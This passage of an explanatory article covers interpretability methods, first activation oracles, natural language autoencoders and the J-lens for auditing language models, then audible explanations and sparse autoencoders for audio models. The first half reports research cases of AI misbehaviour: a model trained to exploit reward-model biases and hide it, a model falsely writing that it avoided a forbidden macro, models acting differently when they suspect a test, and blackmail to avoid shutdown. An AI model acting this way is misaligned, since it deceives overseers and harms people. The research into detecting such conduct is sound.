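h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to length 5, giving (0, 5), before adding it to h, so h′ is (3, 9). This lets the oracle accept vectors of very different lengths.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. The first was to answer questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. The second was to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a statement was true. The third was to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the saved activations. The researchers knew the right answer for every example, and none of the examples came from a model with a planted secret.

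The oracles nevertheless found some of the secrets. They named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For the side constraints, the figures were 59% and 52%. The earlier methods needed hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps, while the oracle needed one question. (The researchers wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts.)

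On one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that uses only the model's output, where researchers start a user message with words like "The secret is" and have the model finish it. The oracle also got the Taboo word right only 21% of the time. Its training had not taught it to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers often sounded as confident as its right ones.

Oracles might also succeed just by recovering the text that the target had read. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, for example that Maria Silva likes pizza. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food. Across several such questions, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, and untrained copies of the models about 5%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The answers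 were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have used something other than the text. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions when asked directly, so an oracle is mainly useful when a model won't answer.

Another test ran the same harmless prompt through an original model and a version of it trained to give bad advice, then gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An AI investigator that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, which was enough to identify the subject of the training, such as risky investments, but not to notice that the advice was bad.

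Like the reporter in the diamond example, the oracle is trained only on questions that people can answer. Its results show that this training can carry over to rather different questions, though the researchers knew the answers to those too.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

An oracle also depends on someone asking the right question, and the wording may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks the way it did, the oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

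Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, produces a description without a question. Nobody needs to know what the activation represents, because a second model tests the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Each round of training goes like this:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save one activation vector from a middle or late layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives this vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
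3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector.
4. The squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, an English text about dogs gives the activation (1, 0). If the verbalizer writes "a text about dogs", the reconstructor might turn this into (0.8, 0.2), and the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the verbalizer writes "a tax form" instead, the reconstructor might produce (−0.5, −0.8), and the error is 1.5² + 0.8² = 2.89. The verbalizer therefore becomes more likely to write about dogs when it receives (1, 0).

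Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If dogs, French and tax are equally common and never occur together, the mean activation is (0, 0), and every activation is a squared distance of 1 from it. An average error of 0.08 then gives an FVE of 0.92. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0. The autoencoders for Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

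This training works poorly when it starts from plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

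### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Marks and colleagues had trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

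The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data, it won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the motive behind them.

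In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the descriptions of activations from the model's answer. Some descriptions connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models, and a few named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the texts used to train the autoencoder. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it also had the secret in its own weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the activation itself contained the name. Researchers could check by giving the same verbalizer activations from a normal model. If it still named the study, the name would be coming from the verbalizer.

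The choice of layer also helped. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Reading activations was also not always the quickest approach. When the agent could search the invented documents and the rest of the text from the model's first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help. But when the agent could also search data from later training, it mostly searched that data instead, and the autoencoder improved its results.

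### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

A small reconstruction error shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that its words have their usual meaning. In the two-neuron example, the verbalizer could write "teapot" for every text about dogs. If the reconstructor learned to turn "teapot" into (0.8, 0.2), the error would still be 0.08.

Similarly, in early experiments without the training on summaries, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished autoencoders for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. But a code could also be based on ideas. If the verbalizer mentioned Russia whenever the target was uncertain,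 the reconstructor could still use that mention after translation, and readers would still misunderstand it.

Comparing descriptions with known facts is therefore a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they knew something the activation should contain, such as the user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, but in one task accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

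The descriptions also contain many plainly false claims about the text. One description of the activations for a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. This is probably the clearest evidence that the reconstruction score doesn't measure truth.

The score has some connection to truth, since deleting a true claim from a description made reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one. But the difference was too inconsistent to settle whether any particular claim was true. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than one-off claims. Anthropic's researchers use both patterns as rules of thumb, but they found them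 by checking claims about the text. Nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's suspicions or plans, which are usually what an auditor wants to know about.

The summaries used at the start of training add to this problem. Researchers had Claude write them by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's thoughts, so its description of a suspicion may partly reflect what Claude would expect a model to suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions "deliberately" steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chatbot conversations.

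### Editing a description to change what the model does

If a description means what it seems to mean, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit". That word already appears in the description of the model's activations at the end of the first line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one resulting vector from the other, and added the difference to the target's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some lines were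 muddled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The vector might have made the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers told the model in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit changed no numbers, so it seems to have altered how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the version of the model available to outside developers.

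These experiments show that the reconstructor often turns words into directions with the expected effect. They provide less evidence about whether a particular description was true before anyone edited it, because the reconstructor could presumably turn an invented sentence into a working direction too.

The method has also helped to explain a flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, references to Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. The discovery is good evidence because it doesn't depend on trusting the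 descriptions, but one success doesn't show how often such leads fail.

### Thoughts that are ready to be put into words

A verbalizer always produces a description, whether or not the target could have expressed the same information itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) looks for the information that a model is ready to express. Its main tool, the J-lens, is the one that turned up "halfway" and "done" while Claude was counting to five. It works by measuring how a small change to an activation would affect the tokens that the model produces now or later:

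J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, h_final is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one, and W is the matrix that turns h_final into a score for each token. The full formula also rescales the result before applying W. The average covers 1,000 prompts.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that depends on one prompt. Suppose adding a certain vector to the activations raises the score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3 in three prompts. The average is 2, so "spider" would rank high in that vector's list. If another vector raises the score by 6 in one prompt but lowers it by 3 in the other two, the average is 0, and "spider" would not stand out.

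Each token in the model's vocabulary thus gets its own direction. The "J-space" consists of all the vectors that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations but has a large effect on certain kinds of answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", its J-space contained "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

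They then repeated this kind of experiment on 90 questions, using representations of the unstated step found without the J-lens. They divided each representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers.

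This result also shows why a natural language autoencoder with a high FVE could miss something important. Its description could account for 90% of the variance and still omit the small part that determines the answer.

The J-lens gave a clear signal on the model with the planted motive. "Reward" and "bias" were among its top 25 tokens even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared for a comparison model without the motive. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice them among more ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

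The paper also found that some information affects the output without passing through the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

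In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and replacing them changed the answer. The J-lens had therefore shown no sign, during the writing task, of information that Claude could express when asked. A harmful habit might go unnoticed in the same way if the model had practised it until it became automatic.

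A model may be unable to express some information even when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger, although other methods can detect it. A verbalizer may have the same limitation because it is itself a language model. The J-lens might list the tokens "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it wouldn't show how the model relates them. The J-lens can also find only words, which may partly explain the finding that Claude reasons through word-like representations.

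The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The experiments concern what information the model can use and report. They do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out.

### Written reasoning as evidence

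Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes much less computation than translating activations. A natural language autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Written reasoning also seems to do some of the work that a model would otherwise do internally. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest parts of the J-space, Claude became much worse at answering maths problems directly, but its performance fell less when it could write out the steps.

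However, a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its behaviour. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro, a shortcut for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a plan to deceive anyone, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work.

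Anthropic reports that the descriptions also showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion in writing. They also appeared for 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can't be observed directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of it changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards recognising a test and fell when they steered the other way. It also fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to sound more natural, for example by presenting a chemistry question as a message from someone in a laboratory. These results support using the descriptions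 to compare tests, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers counted a transcript as showing suspicion if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens did, so sampling 100 would probably have raised the figures.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals more than the descriptions do. In a simulated test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model's writing showed more often than the descriptions that it suspected a test. It mentioned this suspicion in only a small part of each long answer, and the 50 tokens often fell outside that part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that a similar scenario was a test in 71% of its answers. When researchers removed its representations of being tested, in the experiment mentioned earlier, this fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.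 The model's written reasoning had pointed to something that did influence its behaviour.

So it makes sense for an auditor to read a model's written reasoning first, then use descriptions of its activations to look for what the reasoning leaves out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had become harder to oversee by reading their reasoning. Descriptions of activations could help with this, but an auditor who finds a suspicious sentence in one still needs to confirm it with an intervention or a search of the training data.

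## Listening to what sound-processing models have learned

Written descriptions are less useful for models that process sound, because a phrase such as "a harsh buzz after the vowel" could fit many noises. People would learn more from hearing the buzz. Models that recognise speech, music or birdsong take recordings as input, so if researchers find out which parts of a recording a model used, they can play those parts, and listeners can hear whether they contain a voice or a passing car. Sound that presents the parts a model relied on is called an audible explanation. Most other models don't process sound, so anyone who wants to listen to them must first invent a rule for turning their activations into notes.

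The usual alternative is to draw a saliency map over a spectrogram, a picture of a sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and colour shows loudness. Most people find spectrograms hard to read. In *AudioViewer* (2020), participants matched sounds using only pictures. They were right 65.5% of the time with a common type of spectrogram, and 87.9% of the time with the best version of a synthetic face that changed with the sound. Part of the problem is therefore the choice of picture, so bad results with spectrograms don't prove that people need to hear the sound.

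### How two networks recognise spoken digits

*Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) introduced AudioMNIST, a collection of recordings simple enough for testing explanations. Sixty people each said each digit from zero to nine 50 times in English, which gave 30,000 recordings totaling about nine and a half hours.

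The researchers trained two kinds of network to recognise the digit or the speaker's sex. One, a version of the image classifier AlexNet, received a spectrogram. The other, AudioNet, received the waveform as 8,000 numbers per second, called samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. The researchers tested both on speakers who were not in the training data.

| Network | Input | Accuracy: digit | Accuracy: sex |
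|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Spectrogram | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| AudioNet | Waveform | 92.5% | 91.7% |

The figures for sex are less certain because only 12 of the speakers were women, and the researchers used 12 of the men to match. Each test group had six people, so misclassifying one speaker every time would lower that group's accuracy by 17 percentage points. AudioNet did misclassify one speaker fairly consistently.

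Becker and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's score among its inputs. For the same recording of a woman saying "zero", AlexNet's relevance map for the digit differed from its map for her sex. The map for sex highlighted mostly low frequencies, which suggested that the network was using the voice's fundamental frequency, or pitch, and its first few harmonics (multiples of that frequency).

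To test this idea, the researchers stretched the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by a factor of 1.5 and shrank the women's to 0.66 of its length. A man's voice at 120 hertz (vibrations per second) would move to 180, and a woman's at 200 would move to 132. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It now labelled most voices as the opposite sex, so it relied on something the researchers had moved.

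Pitch may not have been the only factor. Stretching the whole frequency axis also shifts the resonances of the throat and mouth, which tend to be higher in women. Researchers could separate the two by changing the pitch without moving the resonances.

For AudioNet, the researchers set some of the signal's samples to zero and measured how well the model still recognised digits. Zeroing a random 1% of the samples lowered its accuracy only from 92.5% to 92%. Zeroing the loudest 1% lowered it to 85%, and zeroing the 1% with the highest relevance lowered it to 77%.

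Setting a loud sample to zero creates a sudden jump in the waveform, which sounds like a click and might by itself confuse the network. The relevant samples tended to be loud, so removing them could do more damage than removing random samples for this reason alone. The further fall from 85% to 77%, compared with removing the loudest samples, is better evidence that the relevance scores identified something beyond loudness.

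AudioNet's accuracy at classifying sex didn't begin to fall until the researchers had removed 60% of the signal at random. They suggest that the network mainly uses the envelope, the overall outline of the waveform, which survives when the remaining samples are spread evenly. If so, a map that marks individual samples shows far more detail than the network uses.

### Playing a relevance map aloud

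The digit maps were harder to interpret. Different parts of the spectrogram mattered for "zero" and "one", but Becker and colleagues couldn't easily connect them to phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The final version of their paper, published in 2023 as *AudioMNIST*, adds audible heatmaps, which let people listen to the relevant parts instead of looking at them.

Turning relevance scores into sound can be simple when a network receives a waveform, because every sample has its own score. Researchers can use the positive scores as volume settings. Suppose three neighbouring samples are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and their relevance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Multiplying them gives 0.45, −0.04 and 0. The first sample stays almost as loud, the second nearly disappears and the third becomes silent. Doing this for the whole recording produces a new one that anyone can play.

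Turning a spectrogram back into sound takes an extra step, because a spectrogram contains the strength of each frequency at each moment but not the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Researchers usually weight the spectrogram by relevance and then reuse the phase from the original recording.

The 2023 paper reports a user study in which people found audible explanations easier to interpret than visual ones. This favours sound, but the study compared a form that everyone knows with one that few people can read. Such a study is also a better test if it uses recordings that the network gets wrong. When the network is right, a listener who recognises the word "seven" can guess that the network answered "seven" without learning anything about how it did so.

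Making a relevance map audible can also add sounds. If a 200-hertz tone gets louder and softer 50 times a second, the result also contains tones at 150 and 250 hertz. Relevance scores can change from one sample to the next, so a listener may hear roughness that was not in the recording the network received.

### Learning which part of a recording to keep

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) describes a method called L-MAC, which trains a second network, the decoder, to choose which parts of a recording's spectrogram to keep. The decoder receives activations from the classifier's four deepest layers and produces a mask that silences everything else. L-MAC then combines the masked spectrogram with the recording's original phase to turn it back into sound.

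Many audio classifiers use a compressed spectrogram that cannot be turned back into a good recording. L-MAC avoids this problem by applying its mask to a full spectrogram, then compressing the masked version to see how the classifier responds.

During training, the decoder tries to minimise a loss that is roughly

L = −a ln(p_kept) + b ln(p_rest) + c × (size of the mask)

Here p_kept is the probability that the classifier gives its original answer when it receives only the kept sound, and p_rest is the same probability for the sound left over. The researchers choose a, b and c. The loss uses the classifier's answer even when it is wrong, because the aim is to explain what the classifier did.

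Suppose a recording contains a barking dog and rain, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. If the mask keeps the bark, p_kept might be 0.9 and p_rest 0.3. With a and b set to 1, the first two terms add up to 0.11 − 1.20 = −1.10. If the mask keeps the rain instead, the probabilities swap and the total is 1.10, which is worse. But keeping the whole recording might give 0.8 for the kept sound and 0.02 for the silence that remains. The total would then be −3.69, so without the penalty on size, the decoder would learn to keep everything.

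Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a classifier of 50 everyday sounds, such as dogs and rain. They used several measures of faithfulness, which are easiest to see in the same example:

- The kept bark raises the probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.9, so this recording counts as an increase.
- The probability could have risen by 0.2 at most and rose by 0.1, so the gain is 50%.
- If the kept sound had given only 0.6, the drop would have been 0.2 out of 0.8, or 25%.
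- Without the bark, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the effect of removal is 0.5.
- "Dog" is still the most likely class for the kept sound, so the classifier gives the same answer.

The next table compares results on mixtures of two recordings for L-MAC and Listen-to-Interpret, an earlier method that also trains a decoder. The middle column is for a version of L-MAC with extra training to improve the sound quality. This training rewards the decoder for producing sound closer to the original recording, but only when the two are already similar.

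| Measure | L-MAC | L-MAC, tuned for sound quality | Listen-to-Interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings with an increase | 60.6% | 45.9% | 5.0% |
| Average gain | 35.9% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 4.8% | 8.1% | 25.7% |
| Average effect of removal | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Same answer for the kept sound | 81% | 74% | 35% |
| Listeners' rating, four published examples | 59.1 | 63.7 | 55.1 |
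| Listeners' rating, five new mixtures | 64.0 | 67.2 | 50.8 |

Listeners liked the tuned version best, but it did worse than the original on every measure of faithfulness. The difference in ratings was small, and only 15 people took part. A fuller, cleaner sound is more pleasant but can include material that the classifier didn't need, which could explain both results.

The ratings also don't measure whether listeners understood the classifier. Participants saw the predicted class and rated, from 0 to 100, how well the audio explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to that class, with instructions to pay attention to audio quality. If the classifier recognised dogs by the jingling of their collars, a faithful explanation would contain jingling, and someone who expected a bark would give it a low rating. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow presents the same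 difficulty.

The faithfulness measures have limits too. L-MAC's decoder was trained to do well on almost exactly these tests, which gave it an advantage over methods that weren't trained that way. A mask that keeps everything would also score perfectly on the average drop, and the classifier would always give the same answer. The size of the mask therefore matters, and L-MAC's masks kept only about 5% or 6% of the spectrogram in tests with added noise or speech.

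A mask can also create a sound instead of selecting one. White noise contains all frequencies at every moment, so a mask could cut the rising and falling line of a siren out of it, like a stencil. When Paissan and colleagues added white noise to their recordings, the classifier was right only 38.6% of the time, but the sound that L-MAC's mask kept raised the classifier's confidence in 84% of cases. The mask may simply have removed interfering noise. Researchers could check by applying the same mask to pure noise. If the classifier still gave the same answer, the evidence would be coming from the mask's shape.

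L-MAC did better in two further tests. In one, the researchers removed the parts that L-MAC marked as most important and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier's accuracy fell faster than when they removed parts at random. In the other, they replaced the original classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, as in the 2018 tests of saliency maps. L-MAC's masks soon changed, while Grad-CAM's stayed almost the same, although Grad-CAM had passed this test with photographs. But L-MAC's success in the second test isn't very surprising, because its decoder had learned to read the original classifier's activations and would probably produce different masks when given any others.

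### Clips that activate part of a speech recogniser

Besides using a mask to explain one decision, people can listen to what a single unit responds to. The simplest way is to run thousands of recordings through the model and play the short clips that activate the unit most.

Researchers have studied the units in Jasper, a network that turns speech into text, using the 20 half-second clips that most strongly activated each one. Units in the early layers tended to respond to single phonemes, and those in deeper layers to longer words. Many early units also responded almost entirely to either men or women, but most of this preference was gone in the deeper layers. If all 20 clips for a unit are of men saying "oh", a listener can't tell whether the unit detects the vowel or a low voice. Averaging the unit's response to each word over many speakers helps to separate the two.

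Researchers could also synthesise a sound for each unit, as feature visualisation does with images. This would not depend on a particular set of recordings, but it would probably have the same drawback as with images. The result would sound like noise unless researchers restricted it, and then listeners would partly be hearing the researchers' idea of a natural sound.

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023) examines neurons in Whisper, a family of models that transcribe speech. An encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio, and a decoder writes the text. EllenaR ran 10,000 two-second recorded clips through the smallest version, which has 39 million weights. For each neuron, she took the clips that activated it most and turned up the volume around the moment when its activation peaked. She left synthesizing clips for future work.

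EllenaR used her own judgement to label 40 of the first 50 neurons in one layer of the encoder. Most labels were speech sounds, such as "m", "ch" or "th", though two were "white noise" and one was "microphone". She didn't test whether other listeners could use the labels to predict how a neuron would respond to new clips.

Playing only the clips that activate a neuron most strongly can also hide its other responses. Some neurons that seemed to detect one phoneme responded to different ones at lower activations. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, re-examined one of these neurons and was less sure that it had several meanings. At lower activations it responded to "sh", "ch" and "dr", which all sound a little like the "j" that activated it most, so it may just be less active when the sound is a worse match for "j". There is a similar disagreement over what counts as a single meaning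 for Cammarata's neurons.

Sadov also found that the neuron labelled "m" had its strongest negative activations during "m" sounds. This seems odd if a high value means the sound is present and a low one means it is absent. He treats such cases as a reason to doubt that each neuron represents a phoneme in a simple way.

Whisper uses a function called GELU instead of ReLU, which may explain part of this. GELU gives almost zero for totals far below zero, but reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at a total of −0.75. If a neuron's total climbs from −5 to 5 during an "m" and then falls back, its activation will dip to −0.17 on the way up and again on the way down. The negative values would mark the beginning and end of the sound. Sadov did notice another neuron whose positive peaks often had a negative value on either side.

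EllenaR also replaced some of the encoder's vectors, each of which covers 20 milliseconds of audio. When she swapped the vectors for half a second of a recording with those for silence, the words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. So information about a word seems to stay in the vectors close to when the word is spoken.

This makes short clips a reasonable but incomplete way to present what the encoder does. Normally, each position in the encoder can use audio up to 15 seconds away in either direction. When EllenaR limited this to 1.5 seconds, the transcript was still recognisable but had many mistakes, such as "what feeding, eating hot wings" for "while feeding even hotter wings". The encoder had been using audio from outside the short window, which a listener who heard only the clip would miss.

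### Sparse autoencoders on audio models

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite activations as a few entries from a large dictionary, also work on sound. Sadov trained one with 200 entries on the smallest Whisper model. Many entries combined similar phonemes, probably because 200 entries were too few for each sound to have its own. One entry was active at word boundaries, even when the speaker didn't pause. When Sadov reversed the effect of an entry that responded to "th", the sound disappeared from several places in the transcript, as the entry's label suggested it would.

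Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied a much larger model, Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about recordings. They trained their autoencoders on about 118,000 clips of speech and other sounds, then chose four clips to represent each feature. A common approach would be to choose the clips with the highest average activation. They also wanted the feature to be active for much of the clip, so they used

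score = (average activation) × (fraction of the clip in which the feature is active)

For example, suppose two clips are each divided into ten parts. In the first, a feature has an activation of 10 in one part and 0 in the others, so its score is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. In the second, its activation is 1 in eight parts and 0 in the others, so its score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second clip scores higher even though the first contains the strongest response. This makes sense for rain or a steady hum, but for a feature that detects gunshots, it might rank a clip with many faint bangs above one with a single loud shot.

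Next, one AI model wrote a caption for each of the four clips, and another summarised what the captions had in common. This summary became the feature's name. Faisal and colleagues did this only for the 5,000 features whose clips were most alike, so the results don't describe a typical feature.

Experts then listened to the clips for 50 randomly chosen features, described them in their own words, and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The average was 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names made in the same way from the model's original neurons. This is good evidence that the names fit the clips. However, the experts heard the same clips that the names were based on and, unlike participants in the experiments on image classifiers, didn't have to predict what else would activate a feature. Four clips can also fit several explanations. If all four contain a crying baby, the feature might detect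 babies, high voices or distress.

The researchers also changed the features to see whether the model's answers about a speaker would change accordingly.

| Intended change in the answer | Using original neurons | Using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 13% | 75% |
| Sad to happy | 8% | 68% |
| Happy to angry | 4% | 47% |
| Female to male | 9% | 61% |

These figures are the share of recordings for which the answer shifted to the target. They show that the features can influence answers about emotion and sex, which clips alone could not establish, but they don't show that the model normally relies on those features to recognise emotion.

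When a model generates sound, researchers can also change a feature and listen to the result. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied systems that compress audio into short vectors and turn them back into sound. They split the vectors into features and trained probes to predict three properties of the sound from those features.

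The probes predicted pitch most accurately, choosing the right one of 66 pitches 75–87% of the time. They chose the right one of 20 loudness levels 17–63% of the time, depending on the system, and the right one of 20 timbre levels 17–46% of the time. The measure of timbre was only the sound's average frequency, weighted by strength, which captures how bright a note is but not much of what distinguishes a violin from a trumpet.

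Paek and colleagues then added the direction for a high C to the features of a choral recording and turned the result back into audio. As they strengthened the change, the pitch moved towards that note while the loudness and timbre stayed largely the same. Such an edit is easy to check by ear, and it shows what a feature does rather than what tends to occur alongside it. But the evidence comes from probes and edited examples rather than tests with listeners.

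The same probes gave a rough picture of how DiffRhythm, a model that writes songs from text, builds one. The model starts with noise and refines it in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre, and loudness was still changing at the end. Someone who played the unfinished song after each step might notice this too, but the researchers used the probes to compare 500 songs, which would be hard to do by ear.

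### When people and models hear different things

Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, trained a small network to recognise musical genres with 94% accuracy. For each three-second clip, the network receives 57 numbers instead of the recording itself. Most of these are averages and measures of variation for properties such as loudness and brightness, so a clip can contain much more than the network received.

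Swapping the two halves of a clip would hardly change most of those numbers, but it might ruin the tune. A person who listened to the clips that activate one of the network's neurons might conclude that the neuron detects a walking bass line, but the network could not have detected one because the averages don't contain the order of the notes.

Das and Hitzler explain the neurons with tags instead. A clip is tagged "loud" if its loudness is in the top quarter of the training data and "soft" if it is in the bottom quarter, and similar rules define "bright", "melodic" and other tags. For each of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, a program looks for a combination of tags that fits the clips that activate the neuron strongly but not those that activate it weakly.

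Das and Hitzler then test the combination on new clips and accept it if at least half of the clips with the right tags push the neuron above 60% of its highest activation. Several neurons passed, and for most of those the difference from other clips was statistically significant. But a combination can pass even if half of the matching clips leave the neuron at or below that level. People may also read too much into the names. "Melodic" refers to a measurement of the harmonic part of the sound, and a clip could score highly without having a memorable tune.

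The tags are less vivid than a recording but closer to what this network was given. For a network that receives the full waveform, the recording would be a better starting point.

Models may also use patterns that people can't recognise by ear. In the first two of the four encoder layers she studied, EllenaR found no features that made sense to a listener. She guesses that these layers respond to patterns of frequencies rather than to familiar sounds. A classifier could also learn to recognise dogs by a microphone's faint hum if most of the barking recordings came from that microphone. A clip that accurately reproduced what the classifier had learned might sound almost silent, and a listener could easily think the method had failed.

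Playing both the sound that a mask keeps and the sound it removes, with the classifier's answer for each, would help listeners. If the classifier still answers "dog" from the hum alone, even a listener who can barely hear the hum will know that something is wrong. Researchers could test whether such explanations are useful by asking people to predict the classifier's answers to new recordings, including ones it gets wrong. Beforehand, one group would hear only ordinary examples, and another would also hear the explanations. If the second group did no better, the explanations would have taught them little about the classifier, even if they sounded natural.

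## Turning the activations of other models into sound

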